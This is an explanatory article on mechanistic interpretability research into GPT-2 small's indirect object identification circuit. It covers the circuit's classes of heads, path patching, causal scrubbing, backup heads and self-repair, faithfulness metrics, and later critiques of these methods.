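# Lessons from the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

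## The task, the circuit and the authors' account

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Until late 2022, most such research either explained simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in broad terms. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) aimed for something between the two. They studied one narrow task that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does well. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" far above "John" as the next word. The authors traced this preference to 26 of the model's components, sorted them into seven classes and proposed a function for each class.

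Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) as a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They put the paper online in November 2022 and presented a version at a workshop at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They presented the full paper at ICLR, a conference of similar standing, in Kigali in May 2023.

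A companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, came out slightly before the paper. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative front end for the forum LessWrong, lists it under 28 October with the same five names. The post describes what the authors learned from doing the paper's experiments, along with some of Redwood's general views on interpretability, for readers who already knew how this kind of model works. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then went through the paper on video with three of the authors in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, where he called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

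### From text to scores

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and 124 million parameters, according to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), which still uses the authors' circuit as a test case. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything earlier components have added.

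Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. From the residual stream a head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of token is relevant to the current position, the key encodes what sort of token sits at a given position, and the value is the content available for copying. The head multiplies the current query with the key at every position so far, and turns the products into weights that add up to 1. Its output at position i is then (up to a final linear map) a weighted sum of values:

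output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · value(j), where the weights a(i, j) grow with query(i) · key(j).

When a(i, j) is large, researchers say that the head attends from i to j. An earlier component can change where the head attends by altering the head's queries or keys, and it can change what the head copies by altering the head's values.

The other components are the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), one in each layer of the model. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and cannot move information between positions. Since completing the John and Mary sentence requires moving a name to the end, the authors concentrated on attention heads and mostly treated the MLPs as black boxes.

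After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities it exponentiates the logits and divides by their total. The total cancels when one compares two candidate words, which gives a convenient relation:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit(Mary) − logit(John)).

### Ranking two names

The authors call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO), and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject (S). They wrote 15 sentence templates and used each with the first two names in either order. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token, so that positions line up across sentences.

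They measured success by the logit difference, which is the IO name's logit minus the S name's. The mean difference was 3.56, so on a typical prompt the IO name was about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the S name. The IO name scored higher than the S name on 99.3% of prompts, but its mean probability was only 49%. Very little of the remainder can have gone to the S name, so roughly half of the probability was on other words. That is reasonable, because "gave a drink to the" and "gave a drink to her" are also good English.

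IOI, as the authors define it, only requires the model to give the correct name a higher probability than the other name. A prompt counts as a success if "Mary" is more likely than "John", even if both probabilities are low and the model's most likely next word is "the".

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, got different results with a stricter score. They let GPT-2 small write the next few tokens on 300 IOI prompts and counted a success only when the first word was the IO name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts, and most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". It was right on 6.7% of the 45 prompts in which somebody gave away the keys, and on more than 92% of the prompts with the other seven objects. The effect persisted when they drew new prompts with other random seeds. Perhaps "the house" or "the car" is a likelier continuation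 of "the keys to" than a person's name, in which case the model could still be ranking the two names correctly.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found the same gap in three models with about a billion active parameters each. All three ranked the IO name above the S name on almost every prompt, but the IO name was the top word overall on 90%, 88% and 59% of prompts. In the last of these models, function words and punctuation marks outscored both names on about 41% of prompts.

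Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the IO name higher on only 57% of prompts, and concludes that the model cannot do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' 99.3%, and Xu does not explain the difference. It also fits poorly with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 79.7%, which is roughly a lower bound on correct ranking for their prompts, because a name that is the top word must also rank above the other name. The authors' figure seems safer to rely on because it comes from a wider range of templates.

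### Swapping activations

The authors formed their first ideas about what individual heads do by looking at attention patterns, then tested these ideas by intervening on the model while it ran. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts, then reruns it on one of them with a chosen component's output replaced by its output from the other. If the logit difference falls, the component was carrying information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses for the task. The authors also devised a narrower version, path patching, which alters only the direct route from one component to another.

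They often drew the second prompt from what they call the ABC distribution, which uses the same template with three different names, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so neither John nor Mary stands out as the answer. Patching a head from an ABC prompt into an IOI prompt keeps the sentence structure but removes the information about the repeated name.

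A knockout replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, in this case ABC prompts. This removes what the component contributes to this task in particular. The authors preferred averages to zeros to avoid disrupting the rest of the computation.

Knockouts also give the word "circuit" a testable meaning. The authors treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour, and researchers can test a proposed circuit by knocking out everything outside it. The authors note that this notion is weaker than the one used at the AI company Anthropic, where Chris Olah and colleagues had worked on circuits before them. The IOI circuit explains GPT-2 small's behaviour only on IOI sentences, and the same heads may do other things in other text. The explanation also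 does not cover individual parameters.

### Three steps and seven classes of heads

In the post the authors condense what the circuit does into a short algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The algorithm is a rule of thumb that happens to work for sentences of this form. It doesn't depend on what "gave" means or on who could sensibly give a drink to whom.

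The table lists the heads that carry it out. In the authors' notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

| Class | Heads | Main attention in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from "and" to the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "and" |
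| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the final "to" to "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | from the final "to" to "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from the final "to" to one or both names |

The model detects the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads rely on previous token heads, which have already written into the position of "and" the information that "John" came just before it. At the second "John", an induction head matches the current name against that information and attends to "and". In ordinary text, if B followed A earlier, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again, which helps the model continue repeated phrases. The authors concluded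 that in IOI, induction heads instead act like duplicate token heads and write a signal at the second "John" about the position of the first.

That signal must then reach the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. The S-inhibition heads carry it there. From "to", they put an average of 51% of their attention on the second "John". They write the result into the residual stream at "to", where it enters the queries of the name mover heads and turns their attention away from the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more. The authors compare the position information to a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of a piece of information instead of a copy of it.

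With their attention to the first "John" reduced, the name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output, which raises its logit. The authors were fairly sure of this role. They found that the value side of these heads copies names, and that the more attention a head gives a name, the more strongly it writes that name.

The negative and backup name mover heads have no obvious place in the three steps. The negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer. Most of the backup heads contribute little until an experimenter knocks out the name mover heads, and then they perform much of those heads' function.

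Some of the remaining heads also don't fit their labels exactly. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also attend to neighbouring tokens, and the authors called them "fuzzy". The authors could not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Nanda lists further gaps, including the role of the MLP layers and how the heads encode the position signal.

The heads in the table add up to 26, as in the post and the first online version of the paper. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR website lists 28 heads in the same seven classes. It does not name them, so the two extra heads can't be identified from it.

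### The authors' lessons

Most of the advice in the post concerns method, and four points stand out:

- Causal interventions are extremely powerful. By swapping in activations from a prompt that differs in one known respect, an experimenter can tie a component to a fact about the input. The logit difference then puts every such experiment on the same scale.
- It is easy to choose the wrong replacement values. In early knockouts the authors used averages that still contained part of the information they meant to remove, and heads that matter appeared to do nothing.
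- Redundancy is common. Every class in the circuit has more than one head, often with apparently identical behaviour. The authors had more trouble with distributed behaviour, where many components each contribute a little, and they suspected that most of what language models do is of that kind.
- The choice of task shapes the result. The authors picked IOI largely because it is crisp and algorithmic, and they warned that other behaviours would probably be harder to explain.

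## Experiments on single paths: path patching and causal scrubbing

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not how its effect reaches the output. For example, if replacing the output of head 8.6 with its output on an ABC prompt lowers the logit difference, the head may have been changing the names' scores directly or changing where some later head attends. Path patching distinguishes between these two possibilities.

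### How path patching works

The method needs two prompts, a sender and a receiver. The prompts are an IOI sentence and its ABC version. The sender is one attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or else the final state of the residual stream. An appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* sets out the procedure, which takes four runs of the model. With 8.6 as the sender and the query of name mover 9.9 as the receiver, it goes like this:

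1. Run the model once on each prompt and store all activations.
2. Start a third run on the IOI prompt. Hold every head at its stored IOI output except 8.6, which gets its output from the ABC prompt.
3. In this third run, let the model recompute its MLPs and its layer norms (rescaling steps), and store the query that 9.9 would now compute. No other head could react, so this query differs from the original one only because of what 8.6 wrote.
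4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with the stored query in place of 9.9's own, and let everything downstream respond normally. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the route from 8.6 to 9.9.

Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A "direct" route here is one that passes through no other attention head, though it may pass through MLPs.

Other Redwood researchers soon extended the method from single routes to any set of routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

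output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Replacing only the innermost x with the new input x′ patches just the path through both layers and gives f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

*The Same But Different* (2024) described path patching as the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability, but noted that on its own it only identifies which heads matter. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) still used it, but on a model with 2 billion parameters because patching one with 70 billion took too much computation.

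### Working back from the output

"Interpretability in the Wild" started at the logits and worked back towards the input. In the first round, each head at the final "to" was the sender and the final residual stream was the receiver. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The paper called the first three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers.

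Finding out what the five heads do required a separate test. "Interpretability in the Wild" took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and computed what a head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers reached 98% on the same test with the sign of their output reversed.

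*Interpretability in the Wild* next examined why the name movers attend to "Mary". It set aside their values, which seemed just to copy whatever name was there. It also set aside the keys, arguing without an experiment that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. That left the queries at "to", where path patching picked out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four routes were patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads were named "S-inhibition heads" because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject (S), "John".

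The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so "Interpretability in the Wild" looked for heads whose output at that position influences them. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values had the largest effects and identified two duplicate token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9). Patching paths into their keys also identified the "fuzzy" heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. A last round of patching, into the induction heads' keys, identified the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11. On sequences of random tokens, these two attend to the preceding token more strongly than any other head in the model.

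### The position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads pass on a token signal (the repeated name) and a position signal (where that name first appeared). To separate the two, "Interpretability in the Wild" returns to ordinary activation patching and replaces the whole output of all four heads at once. The replacements come from sentences in which one or both signals were changed.

The original sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, so the token signal is intact, but John now comes second in the opening clause, which inverts the position signal. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the repeated name comes first, as in the original, so the position signal is intact, but the name is now Mary, which inverts the token signal. Using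 unrelated names in the original order keeps the position signal intact and makes the token signal uninformative.

The authors summarised the six combinations in a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token.

Position is 1 when intact and −1 when inverted. Token is 1 when intact, 0 when random and −1 when inverted.

| Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
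| intact | intact | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| intact | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| intact | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| inverted | intact | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Inverting both signals makes the model score "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it scored "Mary" above "John" before. The position signal matters more than the token signal, because it is the only one of the two that makes the wrong name score higher when inverted alone.

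The formula's reported mean error is 7% of the original logit difference, and all six of its predictions are too low. Its two coefficients are exactly what a least-squares fit gives, but that fit also has a constant term of about 0.28, which the formula omits. Including it would cut the average error to about 3%, so there seems to be a small preference for the right name that doesn't depend on either signal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still uses the formula as its reference model of the task.

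The position signal seems to originate in the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. Presumably the S-inhibition heads read the name directly from the second "John", which they already attend to.

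It is less clear what the position signal consists of. Patching from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two Johns, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues inferred that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences rather than an absolute position. But the names also stayed in the same order in that test, so the signal could equally be a label such as "first name" or "second name". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives some support for the label reading. It breaks the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers into simpler features, some of which mark a duplicate name as coming before or after the word "and".

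### What these experiments leave out

"Interpretability in the Wild" never tested MLPs as parts of the circuit. Path patching recomputes them, so it credits whatever they contribute along a path to the sending head. Knocking out any single MLP after the first does little harm, but the model can't do the task when all of them are knocked out.

A patch also reveals only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example using sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. When they added noise to the input of head 5.6, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead patched the head from a sentence with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. Perhaps the head detects that a number is present, which is true of both sentences. Similarly, patching from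 ABC prompts can't reveal a head whose role in IOI is to detect that a name should come next, since a name fits there in both the IOI and ABC prompts.

All of these results are also averages over a single set of templates. The logit difference varies across prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean. The researchers had no good explanation for this variation, but they suspected that different templates use subtly different circuits and that they had found the one most active overall.

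Path patching can't detect a head that does nothing in the intact model, which is why the backup name movers were found only after a knockout. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace this limitation to interactions between components. They compared two ways of patching a whole head: putting its ABC output into an IOI run to measure how much performance is lost, and putting its IOI output into an ABC run to measure how much is recovered. If two heads can each produce the answer alone, removing one has no effect, while restoring one recovers full performance. If the answer needs both heads, removing one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

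In GPT-2 small, the two methods' rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the replacement prompts only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the replacements came from ABC prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removal understates the backup heads. Restoring heads one at a time makes the duplicate token and previous token heads appear to do almost nothing, because they depend on other heads being active. These figures are for whole heads, but path patching also works by removal, so it should also understate the backup heads.

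The paper lists some checks skipped for lack of time. It doesn't examine the duplicate token heads' weights to see whether these heads detect matching tokens and copy positions. It also leaves out a full weight-level analysis of the induction heads and doesn't investigate how these heads produce a position signal.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers have since tried to patch parts of an activation smaller than a whole head or layer. If the position signal has two values, a single direction in the residual stream could hold it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for such directions by using gradient descent to find the one that changes the model's answer most when patched.

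The search probably shouldn't have succeeded in the MLP of layer 8, since "Interpretability in the Wild" had found no significant role for that MLP in the circuit. Yet patching one direction inside it removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Patching the MLP's entire activation, which includes that direction, instead raised the logit difference by 8%.

A toy network shows how this can happen. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value, because the first has no effect and the second is always 0. Suppose an experimenter patches along the diagonal between the first two values, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The experimenter could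 easily conclude that the network stores its input along that diagonal, but the output changed only because the patch made the second value nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

Something similar appears to happen in GPT-2 small. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the effect of the patch fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar removal made much less difference for a direction they found in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average, and by 127.5% after it.

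Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling the MLP result an illusion. They showed that even the toy network's third hidden value, which does carry the signal, would fail the test of removing the disconnected part. They also pointed out that the MLP patch changed which name was more probable on only 4.2% of prompts, which they would call a failure to find anything.

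This disagreement matters less than it might seem for the IOI circuit, because both groups found very little position information in the MLP and a great deal in the residual stream after layer 8. But the reply complicates the account of the S-inhibition heads. Wu and colleagues found that heads 8.6 and 8.10 matter most in layer 8, but patching both together produced the intended answer less than 20% of the time, and they needed the other heads in the layer to get the full effect. Flipping the answer is a demanding criterion, but the position signal is probably less concentrated than the list of four heads suggests.

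### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests connections one at a time. Redwood developed causal scrubbing, partly inspired by the IOI project, to test a complete explanation at once. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ask researchers to write the explanation as a graph and match its nodes to parts of the model. The algorithm then randomly replaces activations wherever the explanation implies that doing so should make no difference.

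For example, suppose a model takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm may take A's activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but not B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. It may change the third number freely. The algorithm works back from the output and makes such swaps throughout the model. If performance drops, the model depends on something that should be irrelevant under the explanation.

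Chan and colleagues prefer random replacements to averages, partly because of redundancy. If a second component takes over when the first stops working, replacing the first component's output with an average may trigger the takeover and make the first component look unimportant. A random replacement leaves the first component apparently working but supplying the wrong information, so performance drops.

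Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later ran causal scrubbing on the circuit. He kept the correct input on the paths in the circuit and fed all other paths a sentence from the same template with random names. He made no claim about what any head's activation means, so by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' definition, the experiment was really path patching applied to the whole circuit.

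In the looser version he allowed every MLP along the circuit's paths, and 50% of the logit difference remained, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. In the stricter version the heads inside the circuit could only affect each other directly, without MLPs in between, and 22% (±64) remained. The fall from 50% to 22% suggests that the MLPs between the heads contribute much of the circuit's effect on the logit difference.

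The standard deviations describe the spread between prompts. With 100 samples, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points. But the scrubbed model must have given the wrong name a higher probability on many individual prompts. If the results are roughly normally distributed, this happened on about a fifth of prompts in the looser version and more than a third in the stricter one. Variengien did not know what caused the variation, but suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

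Both scores are far below the 87% faithfulness that the paper reports for the circuit. Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. First, the random replacements used in causal scrubbing do more damage than the averages used in the paper. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths, while the paper's test selects heads and leaves every connection between them working, including connections outside the explanation. For instance, the name movers could still benefit from the induction heads' correct outputs through routes outside the proposed circuit.

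He concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought from the 87% figure, but that the new scores were not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, and that many other paths matter too. That seems fair, since an explanation that retains half of the effect captures something real but doesn't fully explain how the model does the task.

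### What the scores mean

It is hard to say more, because nobody had established what a good score would be. Chan and colleagues warned that their usual measure, the percentage of loss recovered, is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and mainly helps in comparing results.

A few months later, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the circuit and causal scrubbing, said his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers when he didn't. The scores he mentioned, about 20% and 50%, resemble Variengien's results but are for other explanations, one of induction heads and one of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance.

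Shlegeris said that scores around 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. With much lower scores, he thought researchers should treat the explanations as partially correct and work out how useful that makes them. He found it plausible that the existing explanations were good enough for work on AI safety, but also that they were too incomplete to be useful.

Researchers can still use scores to check whether a revision has improved an explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching this way on the induction heads of a two-layer model. The standard account of these heads explained 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss, and adding paths to the account in several rounds raised this to 73.5%. Shlegeris similarly proposed using causal scrubbing scores to search for better explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with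 a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

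## Experiments that switch heads off: backup heads and incomplete circuits

In their early knockouts, the authors replaced each head's output with its average over IOI sentences built from the same template as the test sentence. Knocking out the induction and duplicate token heads this way hardly changed the logit difference, which made detecting the repeated name seem unimportant.

The trouble is that an average removes only what varies across the prompts. Roughly, the output of a duplicate token head at the second "John" has three parts:

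output = sentence structure + "this name occurred before" + details of the particular name.

Averaging over IOI sentences removes the third part but keeps the second, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. If the averaging was also done separately for each order of the names, it kept the position signal too, because the repeated name first appears in the same place in every sentence of a group. That would help explain why the knockout did so little damage.

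No name is repeated in ABC prompts, so averaging over them removes the second part as well. Each template had its own average, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. With these averages, knocking out the three duplicate token heads left the isolated circuit with a logit difference of 0.60, and knocking out the four induction heads left 0.97. Both are well under half the whole circuit's logit difference.

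### The backup heads

Since most classes contained several similar heads, the authors wanted to check that they hadn't missed a name mover. They knocked out all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching experiment with these heads knocked out and found that heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors.

*Interpretability in the Wild* labels eight of these heads backup name movers. They belong to no other class and have an effect above 2%, an admittedly arbitrary cut-off. According to the paper, the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's performance.

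The eight heads behave in four different ways. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises that name's score. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". "Interpretability in the Wild" describes this head as copying that name in the main text, but describes its output as negative in an appendix.

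The knockout also changed the negative name movers. They lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. The authors speculated that these heads normally make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers the loss when a prediction is wrong.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group of heads writes directly in favour of "Mary" over "John". They set the name movers' outputs to zero rather than to an average and used a single template, so their totals differ slightly from the original totals.

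| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight documented backup heads restore 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other 133 heads restore 1.17, so the documented backups account for only about half of the repair. The two negative name movers are among the other 133 heads and probably account for much of the rest of the repair.

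The authors guessed, but did not test, that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it might learn backups.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, a circuit could match the model's performance and still omit heads that the model can use. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore proposed three tests. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside a circuit C is knocked out, and let M be the whole model.

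- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. The circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score noticeably.

"Interpretability in the Wild" illustrates the tests with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. C₁ by itself is faithful. But if K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the model still succeeds using C₂, so C₁ is incomplete. The two circuits together also pass the minimality test, because once C₂ is removed, removing any part of C₁ breaks the behaviour.

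The IOI circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which gives the reported faithfulness of 87%. But the appendix on minimality lists the complete circuit's logit difference, before any removals, as 2.62, or 74% of the model's. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which may come from an earlier version of the experiments.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but a small effect was enough to pass. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the logit difference by 0.04, about 1% of the model's total. The test also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. With the other two name movers already removed, removing 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This increase counts as evidence that 9.6 matters, although one would expect removing a name mover to lower the logit difference.

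"Interpretability in the Wild" compares the full circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which has no backup or negative name movers and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit with its 26 heads, so someone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the naive one.

Completeness tests initially distinguished the full circuit from the naive one. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. The naive circuit scored much lower than the model after the same removals because it had no backup heads.

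They then searched for damaging sets more deliberately. At each step they drew ten random heads from the full circuit and added to K the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. They ran this search ten times and kept the sets with the largest gaps between circuit and model. The largest gap was 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, and the naive circuit did about equally badly. One set contained heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, a mix of name movers, induction heads and a previous token head. They couldn't interpret such sets.

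The circuit is incomplete by the paper's own definition, which requires the gap to be small for every set of removed heads. It's harder to say how much is missing, because the search targeted the worst cases and the gaps on ordinary removals were small.

The 87% is also an overestimate because, as Variengien noted, the test leaves connections outside the proposed circuit working. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make the same criticism in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*.

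### Errors that cancel

One of the paper's ICLR reviewers objected that F averages over prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the model's logit difference is 2 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 5 and 2. Both averages are 3.5, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it is off by 3 on each prompt.

Lawrence Chan, who also worked on causal scrubbing, helped the authors with their replies to the reviewers. He agrees that the IOI circuit does poorly if one averages the absolute error on each prompt, but he still thinks the mean logit difference is the right measure here. He argues that researchers who want to explain why a model does well needn't explain the noise in its outputs. A randomly initialised model also gives different outputs on different prompts, and matching all of them would require a detailed explanation of a model that does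 nothing interesting. He adds that this depends on the purpose, since explaining successes isn't enough for someone who wants to understand failures.

This defence works only to the extent that the variation is noise. If the model uses somewhat different circuits on different prompts, as the authors suspected, some of the variation is part of the mechanism. The mean would still show that the circuit captures the typical size of the effect, but not that it predicts what the model does with a given sentence.

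### Self-repair beyond the name movers

The authors asked whether such compensation occurs outside their special case, and it does. Researchers now call the general phenomenon self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a single later attention layer compensated for part of the loss, and most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less.

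This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require training GPT-2 small without dropout and checking whether it still has backup heads.

The negative heads also have a more general function. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that head 10.7 suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. When the name movers in layer 9 are switched off, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by layer 10, so 10.7 has less to suppress. If "John" becomes the stronger candidate, 10.7 would suppress it instead, which may be why the head began to raise the logit difference.

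Copy suppression also helps explain a surprising result from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025), which trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, the model's logit difference had risen to 11.56, and the negative name movers had become stronger even though they work against the right answer. Under copy suppression, a more confident prediction gives these heads more to suppress. The same training made backup head 10.10 behave much like a name mover and raised its direct contribution from 0.4 to 1.8.

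Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified two further sources of repair. One is the final layer norm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. The other is a sparse set of late MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

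### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Like path patching, other methods that score heads in the intact model can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues give an extreme example. Let q be 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are not, and let b be 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is not. The contribution to the answer is

q + (1 − q) · b.

When q = 1, removing the backup changes nothing, so by this measure it looks the same as a head that plays no role. When q = 0, however, the backup supplies the whole answer.

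Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without its name movers. It measures how much each removal changes the scores of all possible next words, giving more weight to words to which the intact model assigns high probability. A head ranks highly if removing it has a larger effect once the name movers are gone.

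Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

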